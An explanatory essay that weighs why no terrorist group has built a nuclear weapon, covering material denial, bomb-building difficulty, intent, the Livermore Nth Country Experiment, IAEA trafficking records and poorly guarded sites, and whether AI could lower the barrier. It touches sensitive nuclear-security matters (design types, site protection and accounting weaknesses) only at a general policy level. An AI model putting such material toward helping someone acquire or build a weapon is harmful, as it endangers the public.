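# Why no terrorist group has built a nuclear weapon, and what that implies for stolen AI model weights

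## The question, the rival explanations and the background they need

Nuclear terrorism is the use of nuclear or radioactive material as a weapon by a non-state group. Officials and physicists have worried about it since the first years of the atomic age, and at least two groups, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, tried to acquire a nuclear weapon. No non-state group is known to have built or detonated one. Scholars disagree about why. States may have kept the material out of reach, the bomb may be too hard to make, or few groups may want one enough to try.

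The disagreement matters for nuclear policy and, more recently, for AI security. The nuclear record looks like a precedent for keeping dangerous people away from AI companies' model weights, the files of learned numbers that let anyone who has them run an AI model. How good a precedent it is depends on which explanation is right, because using stolen weights takes no work comparable to building a bomb from stolen uranium.

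The record of no terrorist group building a nuclear weapon covers only nuclear explosives, not dirty bombs, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a study that the US Congress ordered, distinguishes dirty bombs from state-built nuclear weapons and from improvised nuclear devices, which are crude nuclear explosives that non-state groups make from material they did not produce. The study committee thought a dirty bomb more likely than either, because industry and commerce use suitable radioactive sources and these are easier to get. Such a bomb would kill far fewer people, but it could still do serious economic damage and frighten many.

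### Fissile material and the two basic designs

A nuclear explosion needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium in a form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium is unsuitable because less than one percent of it is the isotope U-235. Raising that share takes an enrichment plant, and uranium with at least 20 percent U-235 is called highly enriched uranium (HEU). Plutonium forms inside reactors and must be separated from the spent fuel. Only states have enriched uranium or separated plutonium, because both require industrial plants. A weapon can in principle use either of two designs. A gun-type device, used at Hiroshima, drives one piece of HEU into another so that together they exceed the amount needed to sustain the reaction. An implosion device, used at Nagasaki, uses conventional explosives to squeeze a core until it is dense enough. A gun-type device is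 much simpler, but it needs more material and is practical only with HEU. An implosion device needs less material and can use plutonium, but the engineering is far more demanding.

### Oppenheimer, Taylor and the two camps

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, gave the earliest well-known warning of nuclear terrorism. At a closed Senate hearing in 1946, someone asked him whether three or four men could smuggle the parts of an atomic bomb into New York and blow up the city. "Of course it could be done," he answered, according to *Robert Oppenheimer, the Bomb, and Nuclear Insecurity* (Bird and Sherwin, 2005). When a senator asked what instrument would find such a bomb, Oppenheimer suggested a screwdriver, for opening the crates. His warning was about delivery, since the question assumed the men already had a bomb. The remedy he had been urging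 on the government that year dealt with the supply of nuclear material. He wanted an international authority to own every uranium mine and every atomic power plant.

Theodore Taylor, a physicist who had designed fission bombs at Los Alamos, thought that stealing nuclear material and making a bomb from it would be comparatively easy. He also expected a growing nuclear power industry to multiply the stock of weapons-grade material by hundreds. In the early 1970s he toured American nuclear installations with the journalist John McPhee, who reported his views in *The Curve of Binding Energy*. Few of Taylor's colleagues shared his urgency. McPhee found that they generally believed hardly anyone could make a bomb without repeating the Manhattan Project, the vast wartime programme that produced the first ones.

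Most of the present argument had already been made by the end of 1974. That November, in *A bomb designer's treatise, and his profile*, the physicist William Higinbotham reviewed McPhee's book and one that Taylor had written with the lawyer Mason Willrich. He thought Taylor had largely refuted the claim that a group could not build a weapon even with the material. He considered motivation an open question. Government facilities had long handled large amounts of HEU and plutonium, which would have been attractive targets had anyone wanted to divert them. He also believed that good safeguards could make the risk very low at modest cost.

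Graham Allison of Harvard, a former assistant secretary of defense, argues in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* (2009) that terrorists want a bomb, could get the material and could build a crude device from it, so only determined government action will prevent an attack. His colleague Matthew Bunn stresses that thefts of fissile material already happen and that a tiny fraction of the world's stock would be enough for a catastrophe. John Mueller, a political scientist, argues in a chapter for the Cato Institute that terrorist groups have shown little desire for a bomb and made even less progress towards one, because the attempt can fail at any of a long series of steps. The two sides are usually called "alarmist", which is the critics' word, and "sceptic". Their numerical estimates of the danger are very far apart.

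Allison and Mueller disagree less about the premises. Allison calls producing the material the hardest threshold, and Mueller thinks it is beyond any stateless group for the foreseeable future. Mueller also accepts that building a device from stolen material is the most plausible route. *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat* (Jenkins and Lauder, 2016) presents both sides of the debate. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism analyst at RAND, thinks the threat is overblown, and John Lauder, a former CIA nonproliferation official, thinks it is growing. The two views conflict about how likely an attack is, although Henry Sokolski, who introduced the pair, wrote that it would be a mistake to call either one wrong. Still, both sides accept the same sequence of steps to a bomb, and much of their disagreement is about which step stops terrorists.

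### Four routes to a weapon or its material

A group that cannot make fissile material has to get it, directly or indirectly, from a state. The National Academies committee concluded that a nuclear attack by terrorists would require a state's complicity, the failure of its controls, or the failure of the state. These conditions allow four routes, each of which could in principle give the group either a finished weapon or only the material.

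Outsider theft is a raid or a break-in. Mueller considers a successful armed theft exceedingly unlikely, because guards would resist and pursuit would begin at once. Finished weapons present further obstacles, since states fit them with protective devices and may store their components in separate vaults. Civilian research reactors that run on HEU are easier to steal from. Allison (2018), in *Nuclear Terrorism*, notes that states often guard and monitor these reactors less strictly than military sites, and considers the closure or conversion of more than fifty of them since 2004 a real gain.

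Insider theft means that a person with authorised access steals or helps a thief. Mueller finds this more plausible than a raid, but he expects investigators to go straight to the few people who could have done it, and he points out that the helpers would have reason to fear their partners. His argument works only if somebody notices the loss. Bunn, whom Allison quotes, replies that almost none of the HEU and plutonium seized over the years had been missed before it was seized.

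Anything for sale on the black market must first have left a state's control, so the market is more a second stage than a separate source. A buyer doesn't have to carry out the theft but faces other problems. *Nuclear Terrorism* (Moore 2006), a review essay that takes the danger seriously but finds Allison's account of it exaggerated, describes a trade full of police stings and swindlers, in which genuine buyers and sellers struggle to find each other.

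The last route is a gift or sale by a government. Mueller supports the sceptics' case by quoting Bunn, an opponent, who judges that a dictator bent on keeping power is "highly unlikely" to hand such a weapon to people he cannot control, because investigators might trace it back to him. The group might also use it on a target the donor never approved, or foreign intelligence might have infiltrated the group. Allison is less sure. North Korea helped Syria build a reactor for producing plutonium and, by Allison's account, faced almost no consequences when this came out. The episode makes the threat of punishment less credible, but it is weaker evidence about terrorists, since selling a reactor to another government is very different from giving a bomb to a group that nobody can hold to account.

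### What each explanation predicts

Denial means that groups failed because states kept nuclear material out of their reach. Most official policy rests on this explanation. Litwak's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* assumes that terrorists have the intention and says that prevention depends on foiling their efforts to acquire the capability. Difficulty means that groups could not build or deliver a device even if they had the material. Lack of intent means that few groups wanted a nuclear weapon enough to pursue one seriously. A fourth possible explanation is disruption, which means that police, intelligence services or armies broke up a group or its programme. Disruption acts on the people, whereas denial restricts access to the material.

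| Explanation | What the record should contain if this is the main cause |
|---|---|
| Denial | Repeated attempts to steal or buy material, most of them failures, with more success where guarding is weak |
| Difficulty | Groups that got enough material and then stalled: abandoned workshops, duds, long searches for specialists |
| Lack of intent | Few attempts even where guarding is weak, and little money or staff for the work |
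| Disruption | Programmes that were making progress until a raid, an arrest or an invasion |

The prediction about difficulty is the hardest of these to check. No group is known to have held enough fissile material for a bomb, so the absence of failed bombs is almost no evidence of how hard one is to build. That evidence has to come from other sources, mainly exercises and the opinions of weapon designers.

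Building a bomb also involves difficulties beyond physics. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Terrorists' Nuclear Capabilities* ranks acquiring the nuclear material as the hardest step, but says a group would also have to recruit experts in many disciplines, find specialised equipment and survive the chemical and radiological hazards. It also says that a crude device for delivery by truck or ship would be far easier to make than anything in the American arsenal, so comparisons with state programmes can mislead. Allison is alarmed about the threat, yet he calls organisational capability the terrorists' "Achilles' heel". He thinks motives, means and opportunities for mass killing have grown since 2001, but that competent planners have stayed rare.

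Disruption is a strong explanation for the years after 2001. Allison credits the campaign that killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders "first and foremost" with preventing the attack that Osama bin Laden wanted. But disruption can only explain the failure of groups that had a programme to break up. It does not explain why so few groups started one, or why no group built a weapon in the quarter-century between Taylor's warning and the invasion of Afghanistan.

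### Why the causes are hard to separate

Moore's essay lists four things that an attack with an improvised device requires: motivation, material, "mind-power" and movement to the target. All four are necessary, so the chances multiply. For any one group over some period,

P(attack) = P(tries) × P(gets material, if it tries) × P(builds a device, if it has material) × P(delivers it, if it has a device).

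Disruption can lower any of the four terms, but an observer of the final outcome sees only their product. Suppose there are two imaginary worlds, with the last two terms combined into one. In the first, half of all capable groups try, 2 percent of those get material, and half of those succeed in building and delivering a bomb. In the second, only 2 percent try, but half of those get material and half of those succeed. The chance of an attack per group is 0.5 percent in both worlds, so decades without an attack would look the same. But weaker guarding would affect them very differently. If the chance of getting material rose to one half in the first world, the chance of an attack would rise 25-fold. In the second, it would at most double, even if every group that tried got material.

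The terms also influence one another. A rational group will try for a bomb only if the chance of success, times the value it puts on success, outweighs the money, people and exposure required. Strong guards lower the chance of success, and hard engineering both lowers it further and increases what the attempt requires. Either can keep a group that wants a bomb from trying to get one, which from outside looks like lack of intent. Mueller suggests that groups looked briefly at the possible routes and concluded that the enormous effort would probably fail. Charles Ferguson, William Potter and their co-authors, whose book Moore reviews, likewise thought that the technical barriers alone put most groups off. Jenkins (2008), in *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?*, wants policy to encourage this effect, and urges American leaders to convey that attempts to acquire a nuclear capability will fail and that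 the authorities will discover them. Where groups believe that message, denial works without producing any failed thefts, and the prediction in the table no longer holds.

Denial and difficulty are also hard to separate because the material a group can get affects which design it can attempt. A group with plenty of HEU can attempt the simpler gun-type device. If security limits the group to small amounts of HEU, or to plutonium, it needs the more difficult implosion design. Good security therefore makes the bomb harder to build as well as the material harder to get, and a group that seems to have given up because it lacked engineers may have done so because it lacked enough uranium for the simpler design.

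Successful prevention also removes the evidence that it worked. Allison gives the example of Ukraine, which held enough material for 15 bombs in 2010 and had sent it all away by 2012, two years before armed groups began seizing government buildings in the east of the country. He may well be right that this averted something terrible, but nobody can observe what those groups would have done with the material. The most informative cases are ones where one term changed sharply while the others stayed the same. The Soviet collapse of 1991 comes closest, since it weakened control over an enormous stockpile without making bombs easier to build, although the United States soon began paying to restore security.

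## Design exercises and expert judgements on how hard a bomb is to build

The evidence on how hard a bomb is to build comes from paper designs and the judgements of weapon scientists, because no event comparable to the Soviet collapse has tested it. The most instructive design exercise took place between 1964 and 1967 at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons.

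### The Nth Country Experiment

After France tested a bomb in 1960 and became the fourth nuclear power, American analysts began to worry about an "Nth country" that might come next. The Livermore laboratory set out to learn whether such a country could design a weapon without access to secrets. It gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates in physics. Robert Selden, another new PhD, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use only unclassified publications and computing and other unclassified technical help from the laboratory. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, according to records published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington. The managers feared that a facial expression might give away an answer.

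The physicists chose a plutonium implosion weapon, although they acknowledged that a gun-type design would have taken much less time. They thought implosion offered more potential to a country that wanted to keep improving its weapons, and they found it a more appealing problem. Bunn and Wier (2006), in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, write that a gun-type bomb also looked too easy to impress future employers. Two Livermore reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results than an interesting problem. Dobson and Selden had a complete first design by the end of 1965 and finished their report a year later, after about three person-years of work. The laboratory judged the design credible. James Frank, the experienced weapon designer who edited the report, told them that a bomb built from their design would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same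 order as Hiroshima.

So by 1967 secrecy about weapon design was no longer much of an obstacle to three able physicists, even with the harder design. But the exercise simulated a state, and the participants assumed they had nearly everything a terrorist group would lack, including explosives plants, fabrication shops and a test bunker, with capacity for five to ten weapons a year. The largest expense would have been producing the plutonium, at roughly $60 million to build the facilities and $10 million a year to run them with several hundred employees. Nobody in the experiment had to steal plutonium, machine it or avoid detection. When the design took longer than the planned year, the laboratory renewed the physicists' appointments.

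Even the design work was easier than it would be for a real group. Christoph Wirz and Emmanuel Egger, physicists at Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, explain in *Use of nuclear and radiological weapons by terrorists?* (2005) that when the participants needed an experimental result, they described the test they wanted, and a team with bomb-design experience calculated the outcome and sent it back. A terrorist group would have to run such tests itself, with materials that are hard to obtain and at some risk of discovery. It could also misread the results. Since nobody built or tested the Livermore weapon, its yield is unknown.

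The participants were unusual too. Asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. The laboratory selected strictly, and these three ranked in the top quarter of American PhD physicists. He also doubted that stolen blueprints could replace such ability, since understanding is much harder to pass on than documents. Sociologists call such understanding tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn through practice and from colleagues and cannot fully write down. Selden, who went on to design weapons at Livermore and Los Alamos, later thought that a terrorist group could build a bomb "if they're really technically savvy and have a lot of resources".

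Bunn and Wier mention two other demonstrations. In the 1970s a Princeton undergraduate designed an implosion bomb for a paper but didn't build one. His professor, the physicist Freeman Dyson, gave him an A, and the government classified the paper. In the other demonstration, Senator Joseph Biden asked the three American weapon laboratories whether terrorists who had the nuclear material could make a crude bomb. They said yes, and by Biden's account they built a gun-type device a few months later and brought it into a secure Senate hearing room. Apart from the nuclear material, every component was legally on sale. This is better evidence than a design, but the builders worked for weapon laboratories, so it shows that the parts are available but doesn't show that outsiders could make them work.

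### The official assessments

*Nuclear Proliferation and Safeguards* (1977), the Office of Technology Assessment's report to Congress, concludes that a small group with no access to classified literature "could possibly" design and build a crude device if it had the material. The group would need at least one person able to understand the technical literature in several fields and one versatile technician, and the equipment would cost less than a million dollars. The report also warns that the builders probably could not predict the yield, the device might fail completely, and a careless worker might die. Its chapter on terrorists, *The Non-State Adversary*, limits the conclusion to "some clever and competent" groups. In *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism*, Jenkins (1977) was blunter about the technical point and wrote that it can be done, but he saw no inevitable progression from groups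 that might attempt nuclear terrorism to groups that actually would.

Ten years later Carson Mark of Los Alamos, Theodore Taylor and three co-authors published *Can Terrorists Build Nuclear Weapons?* Bunn and Wier call it perhaps the most authoritative public treatment, partly because experts with differing views had to negotiate its wording. The paper distinguished crude devices, based on the designs of 1945, from compact and sophisticated ones. It concluded that a group with no experience of weapons could build a crude device if it met several requirements, including a relatively large amount of material and people with skills that hijackers and raiders do not normally have. To have a device ready soon after the theft, the group would have to prepare carefully over a long period, and then steal material in the form it had prepared for. The paper ruled out a sophisticated device for any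 "fly-by-night terrorist group". Even the experienced weapon laboratories sometimes found that their efforts were flawed.

Bunn and Wier quote this study to support their view that terrorists could build a bomb, while the University of Vermont's *Nuclear Devices Are Beyond the Abilities of Terrorists*, a file of evidence for student debaters, quotes it for the opposite conclusion. Both can find support in it because its finding is conditional, and the condition, "a number of requirements", covers almost everything in dispute.

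Later American assessments were less guarded. A 1998 Defense Department report judged that groups with fissile material could "likely" produce a device with a significant yield. In November 2001, CIA analysts saw a real possibility that al-Qaeda could develop a crude nuclear device.

The studies that found a crude terrorist bomb plausible provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because the same few people worked on several of them. People who rate the risk high often point out how many studies agree. Bunn and Roth (2017), for example, refer to numerous government studies. Mark chaired the weapons task force for the Office of Technology Assessment's 1977 study, and Taylor and Selden were members. Mark and Taylor then wrote the 1987 study. William Higinbotham, who had already judged in 1974 that Taylor was largely right about bomb-building, sat on the 1977 advisory panel,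 as did Taylor's co-author Mason Willrich. The 1967, 1977 and 1987 studies therefore agree partly because a few experts repeated their own earlier judgements. This overlap doesn't make the conclusion wrong, since few people outside that circle knew enough to judge.

### Crude devices and military weapons

Bunn and Wier argue that building the bomb is the easier part. They cite a Defense Department estimate that 90 percent of the difficulty of making a nuclear weapon lies in producing the nuclear material, which took more than 90 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget. They also accuse critics of confusing a crude device, which could be unsafe and unreliable, with the weapons a state would put on a missile or an aircraft.

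The 1977 assessment estimated that a state would need more than a dozen well-trained people, about two years and a few tens of millions of dollars to build dependable weapons, not counting the material or the scientific base it already had. It estimated that a crude device would cost a fraction of a million dollars.

The 90 percent figure shows that a group with stolen material skips the part of the work that costs states the most, but not that a small group could do the rest. The figure is a share of a state's effort, and a tenth of a very large undertaking may still be more than a small group can manage. Spending is also a poor guide to the chance of failure, since a cheap step can still go wrong.

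Wirz and Egger agree that getting the material would be a group's greatest challenge, but they are much more pessimistic about its chances once it has the material. In their view, building a bomb takes a detailed blueprint, not just the general descriptions that are easy to find. Even a group with a blueprint would almost certainly have to redesign the weapon around whatever material and explosives it could get. To do that, it would have to understand why the original designers made each choice, which takes nearly as much expertise as starting from scratch. The metalworking is also dangerous and needs specialists. They conclude that nuclear weapons are "most likely out of reach for terrorists".

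In his chapter for the Cato Institute, Mueller quotes stronger language from the same article: the task "could hardly be accomplished by a subnational group", and the requirements in several fields "verge on the unfeasible". He applies this to crude bombs in general, but the passage is about implosion devices. Wirz and Egger say only that the obstacles to gun-type devices are clearly smaller, though not negligible.

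The distinction narrows the disagreement, because Bunn and Wier also consider implosion a significantly greater challenge. They think a technically sophisticated group could build a crude implosion bomb, but that an inexperienced one might need several non-nuclear test explosions, which could expose its plans. So the two pairs of authors disagree directly about a group that has only plutonium, or only a little HEU, but much less about a group with plenty of HEU, which is the kind that worries governments most.

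The views of Stephen Younger, a former head of nuclear weapons research and development at Los Alamos, are harder to reconcile with Bunn and Wier's. In passages that Mueller quotes, Younger is amazed that self-declared experts, many of whom have never seen a real nuclear weapon, hold forth on how easy it is to make one. He says that no available information is detailed enough for "the confident assembly of a real nuclear explosive", and calls the idea of a terrorist bomb "far-fetched at best". But the group he has in mind works in isolation, with unreliable electricity and little access to tools. Bunn and Wier imagine a front company in a developed country, and note that South Africa assembled its weapons in an ordinary-looking warehouse. Younger's standard of confident assembly is also demanding. A state would insist on it, but a terrorist group might accept a considerable risk of a dud.

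His credentials are a reason to take his judgement seriously, but they don't settle the question, because Taylor had also designed bombs at Los Alamos and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

### The argument from Iraq

Sceptics also point to Iraq. A critic quoted by Bunn and Wier wrote in 1998 that Iraq had struggled unsuccessfully to produce even a crude weapon despite its vast resources and expertise, so a small terrorist group would hardly find it easier. Wirz and Egger put the Iraqi effort at $10 billion and 7,000 workers.

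Bunn and Wier reply that Iraq spent its billions on producing the material, which terrorists would have to steal or buy anyway. The reply is sound, because Iraq had not produced enough HEU for a weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the attempt. Iraq's failure is therefore not evidence against Bunn and Wier, but it doesn't support them either, since a programme that never reached fabrication cannot show that fabrication is easy.

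Iraq's experience may still show that a well-funded, well-staffed programme also needs good management. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, whom Mueller cites, has found that administratively dysfunctional states have great trouble acquiring nuclear weapons. A terrorist group would need a far smaller organisation than a state does, but it would have to recruit and supervise its specialists in secret.

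### Whether AI lowers the barrier

A capable AI model can find, understand and combine the technical literature of several fields, which is part of what the Livermore physicists brought to their task. The smallest team that the 1977 assessment considered adequate included one person to do this. If a lack of knowledge is what holds terrorists back, AI could matter a great deal.

In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, held workshops on the subject with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The Forum's *Research Update* (2026) identifies access to high-quality nuclear material, rather than hazardous knowledge, as the main bottleneck for a malicious actor. It describes the nuclear field as better protected than biosecurity and cybersecurity because of its physical barriers and mature security arrangements.

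This is an expert judgement, not a measurement of how much a model helps someone build a bomb. The organisers focused the workshops on theft and sabotage and left out weapon development, because assessing it requires classified information. The Forum's members sell the models in question, so a finding that directs attention to guarding nuclear sites is convenient for them. The finding does agree with what both Bunn and Wier and their Swiss critics wrote about nuclear material two decades earlier. The workshops are a weaker guide on knowledge, because models have become much more capable since 2025.

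How much AI could add to the danger depends on how hard a bomb is to build without it. If a group with material already has a 50 percent chance of building a device, as someone persuaded by Bunn and Wier might suppose, even a perfect AI adviser could at most double the risk. If the chance is 1 percent, as someone persuaded by Younger might suppose, an adviser that raised it to 20 percent would multiply the risk by twenty. These numbers are only illustrations, but they imply that people who are reassured by how hard a bomb is to build have more reason to worry about AI than people who never thought it very hard.

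That worry applies only to the knowledge needed to build a bomb. Wirz and Egger also list scarce materials and a lack of experience in handling them, and a model can give advice about both but cannot provide the materials or the experience. It might be more able to supply the experimental results missing from the open literature. At Livermore, experienced designers calculated those results for the participants, and only people with access to classified data could check whether a model can do the same.

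AI could also weaken denial directly. Experts at the workshops thought a model might help thieves piece together public information about a facility, plan an attack, or deceive and manipulate its staff. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests that testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites may be more useful than concentrating on what models know. A group that believes AI will solve its engineering problems may also be more willing to look for material, even if it is wrong.

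### From a design to a real group

The paper designs produced in these exercises are a fair rebuttal to the security chief of Russia's atomic energy agency, who once said it was "absolutely impossible" for terrorists to make a nuclear device even if they had the nuclear material. But the exercises don't show how often a terrorist group would succeed, because the Livermore physicists did not have to worry about informers or arrests and could expect honest answers from everyone who helped them.

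Real groups have done worse with easier projects. Bunn and Wier report that al-Qaeda concluded that trying to make nerve gas with only its members' expertise had wasted effort and money. Bunn told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that a nuclear effort would take a well-organised group able to keep a focused project going for a substantial period. He said the group would also need some knowledge of physics, considerable knowledge of explosives and some ability to machine material. Design exercises mostly test the physics, so they provide very little evidence about whether a hunted organisation could keep the other skills together for long enough.

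Expert opinion is limited in a different way, because weapon designers can check their beliefs about weapons against tests, but none of them has watched a terrorist group with enough fissile material try to build one. They have therefore had no chance to learn from experience how such an attempt would go. Their answers also depend on the group they picture. Selden and Younger may both be right, because Selden pictured people with technical skill and ample resources, and Younger pictured people without reliable electricity.

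For policy, the most capable group matters more than the typical one. Bunn and Wier claim less about such a group than their critics sometimes suggest. They think a nuclear attack might be among the hardest operations a terrorist group could attempt, but that if a sophisticated group got the material, there would be "few grounds for confidence" that it would fail. This is a reason to guard the material, not a forecast of an attack. Difficulty can plausibly explain why weak groups have failed, but no government can safely rely on it to stop a strong one. How much denying terrorists the material has contributed depends on how well states have kept hold of their uranium and plutonium.

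## Records of stolen, seized and poorly guarded nuclear material

Known thefts of highly enriched uranium and plutonium add up to a few kilograms, out of a world stock of well over a thousand tonnes. This is the best evidence that terrorists have no bomb because they were denied the material. But nobody knows how many thefts went unnoticed, and for decades terrorists left alone some sites that a small armed group could probably have entered.

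### How much there is and how states guard it

Independent analysts at the International Panel on Fissile Materials estimate that the world has roughly 1,200 tonnes of HEU and 550 tonnes of separated plutonium. Exact figures are unavailable because much of the material is military and governments publish little about it. Russia and the United States together hold 79 percent of the weapons-usable material, according to the latest global security index from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), a Washington non-profit that campaigns for stronger nuclear security. The world's HEU stock is slowly shrinking, although several countries are adding to theirs. Separated plutonium is accumulating in countries that reprocess spent reactor fuel.

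The risk of theft depends more on the number of sites that hold nuclear material, and on the security of the weakest one, than on the tonnage they hold. Thieves will look for the weakest site. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, points out that a site with enough material for a thousand bombs is hardly more dangerous than one with enough for ten.

That is why governments have worked so hard to remove HEU from civilian sites altogether. The United States, later with Russia's help, has converted research reactors to fuel below 20 percent enrichment, which is no use for a crude bomb, and has shipped the old HEU fuel back to the country that supplied it. The number of countries holding at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material fell from 32 in 2012 to 22 by 2018.

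Sites that hold nuclear material protect it with layers of fences, alarms, barriers and vaults, each of which either detects an intruder or slows one down. The system works if the layers delay an intruder after the first alarm for longer than armed responders take to arrive. A thick wall outside the first sensor therefore adds little, because responders have not yet been alerted while the intruder is getting through it.

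States also grade protection by how useful the material would be to a bomb-maker. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, publishes guidance that sorts material by type, quantity and enrichment and reserves the strictest measures for larger amounts of HEU and plutonium. Spent fuel can have lighter protection because its radiation endangers anyone who tries to carry it off. The guidance is not binding, and Bunn wrote in 2006 that security tended to match each country's own rules, which varied widely. He noted that a government has little reason to spend heavily on security if it thinks the danger is remote or expects the theft to happen in another country. An amended treaty on physical protection has since come into force, but NTI counts 47 countries that have not ratified it.

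Guards and fences do little to stop an employee who carries material out in small amounts. Accounting is supposed to catch that. The operator adds what came in during a period to what the plant held at the start, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with a physical count. The two never match exactly, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks to equipment. If a plant handled 1,000 kilograms a year and measured to within 1 percent, its operator could not tell from the books alone whether 10 kilograms were missing. Bunn makes the same point about processing sites with a large annual throughput, where insiders have more chance to take a little at a time unnoticed. Plants therefore add cameras, seals, radiation detectors at exits and rules against working alone. The limits of accounting also help explain why hardly anyone had noticed that the seized material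 was missing before it was found.

### What the trafficking database contains

Governments had reason to fear a black market in bomb material because of the Soviet collapse, Pakistan's growing stockpile and the network through which the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan sold enrichment technology. The main official record is the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, which covers any incident in which nuclear or other radioactive material left regulatory control. States report to it voluntarily.

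The IAEA's database held 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The IAEA classes 359 of them, about 8 percent, as connected or probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, and 3,147 as unconnected or probably unconnected. The other 1,120 are undetermined, which means that the reporting state gave too little information to judge, according to the IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)*. These undetermined incidents outnumber those with a known or probable link to trafficking or malicious use by about three to one.

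Few of the incidents involved material that could be used in a bomb. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* reports that only 14 percent involved nuclear material of any kind, a category that includes natural and low-enriched uranium. The rest involved other radioactive material or contaminated goods such as scrap metal. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* gives an earlier count of 290 incidents that involved trafficking or malicious intent, of which twelve involved enriched uranium and two involved plutonium. Most seizures of weapons-usable material have been of gram quantities, and the last kilogram-scale seizures were in 1994.

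Bunn gives a higher, earlier count. By 2005 the IAEA had listed 18 seizures of stolen HEU or separated plutonium that the states concerned had confirmed. He adds that governments would not confirm some other seizures. The later count is probably lower because it includes only cases that the agency classed as trafficking or malicious use. Both counts are so small that a few classification decisions, or a few governments' refusals to confirm seizures, can change them noticeably.

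The American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports that the agency's database contains 730 thefts and attempted thefts, almost 55 percent of them during transport. In the past decade the share was nearly 70 percent. In more than 59 percent of the transport cases, nobody has recovered the material. The agency estimates that about 20 million shipments of nuclear and other radioactive material take place every year. Most of the stolen items were radioactive sources for industry or medicine, which a thief may have taken by accident along with the vehicle. They matter much more for dirty bombs than for nuclear explosives. Fewer than 30 of the 730 cases have a confirmed link to trafficking.

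Trends in the database are hard to interpret because they reflect reporting habits as well as crime. States reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 the year before, and the IAEA attributes the rise to late reports of older incidents. Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything that year. An earlier jump, in 2006 and 2007, came from one state changing how it reported. Reported incidents involving nuclear material have declined over the long run, which is encouraging, but reporting is voluntary, so this doesn't prove that thefts have declined.

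The evidence that insiders are involved is more consistent. In a companion article to its index, NTI (2026) states that insiders played a role in nearly all documented cases of nuclear theft or sabotage. Twenty years earlier, Bunn had found that even the known thefts by outsiders had inside help. Security in some of these cases was very poor. After one theft in the 1990s, a Russian military prosecutor concluded that "potatoes were guarded better".

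The documented cases probably understate the share of thefts committed by insiders. A break-in usually leaves a cut fence or a triggered alarm, while an employee who takes a small amount may leave no noticeable trace. So the lack of known armed raids is fairly good evidence that few took place, but the short list of known insider thefts is much weaker evidence that such thefts were rare.

Mueller's expectation that investigators would quickly find an insider also looks too optimistic. In 2014, sabotage at the Doel nuclear power plant in Belgium shut down a reactor and cost about €30 million. NTI reports that a seven-year investigation confirmed an insider was responsible but could not find enough evidence to charge anyone. Sabotage differs from theft, and a government would presumably try harder to find stolen bomb material, but the Belgian investigators had plenty of time and a limited number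 of suspects.

### Sellers without buyers

In his chapter for the Cato Institute, Mueller treats the trafficking record as reassuring. The known thefts of HEU come to less than 16 pounds (about 7 kilograms), far less than a crude bomb would need, even if one buyer had collected all of it. The thieves also had no real buyers. Most had stolen something they believed to be valuable and then looked for a customer, who often turned out to be an undercover policeman.

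The two sides agree on the facts about the missing buyers. Bunn writes that none of the known cases of stolen highly enriched uranium or plutonium appears to have involved a real buyer or come close to a successful sale. Consistent with this, the IAEA's newest summary reports that confirmed trafficking is rare and largely opportunistic, usually involves small quantities, and is motivated by money.

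Bunn replies that seizures show only the thefts that somebody caught. Competent thieves with a buyer already waiting may go undetected. This is a serious objection, because looking for a buyer exposes a thief to informers and police stings, and someone who steals to order doesn't have to look for one.

How much the record can rule out therefore depends on how often the police catch thieves who have a real buyer. Suppose they catch half of them. Five such thefts would have about a 3 percent chance of all going undetected, so the absence of any known case would be strong evidence that there were very few. If the police catch only one such thief in twenty, even 58 thefts would have about a 5 percent chance of all going undetected. These catch rates are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real ones.

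Bunn accepts that if the bias is modest, the known cases confirm how hard it is for buyers and sellers to find each other. He also thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that much material from old undetected thefts remains unsold. As of 2006, nobody suspected that any documented seizure involved material stolen long before. Nuclear workers in the former Soviet Union who might have hidden material in the worst years were earning a living wage again, so they had less reason to sell it.

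The objection also weakens the argument that there has been no attack because terrorists were denied bomb material. The more material one believes has disappeared undetected, the less denial can explain the absence of a bomb, and the more one must attribute it to the difficulty of building one or a lack of intent. Someone who credits denial would do better to accept Mueller's reading of the thefts, at least roughly, and argue that security kept them so small.

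Some people have wanted to buy nuclear material. A Russian criminal trial in 2003 revealed that a businessman had offered $750,000 for stolen plutonium to sell to a foreign client. Bunn thinks the case may have had a link to terrorists, but one of the news reports he cites calls the people sentenced "plutonium con artists", so the businessman may have found only swindlers. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda also tried to buy material on the black market. In the known cases, none of the would-be buyers got bomb material, and the sellers who had some did not find buyers.

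### Weakly guarded sites that nobody attacked

Denial explains another part of the record less well. Bunn described nuclear facilities, particularly research reactors that ran on HEU, whose entire security was a night watchman and a chain-link fence. Terrorists had shown in other attacks that they could overcome much stronger security. Yet he found no confirmed case of terrorists attacking a nuclear site or transport from outside while clearly intending to steal a weapon or material, and he called this absence "something of a puzzle".

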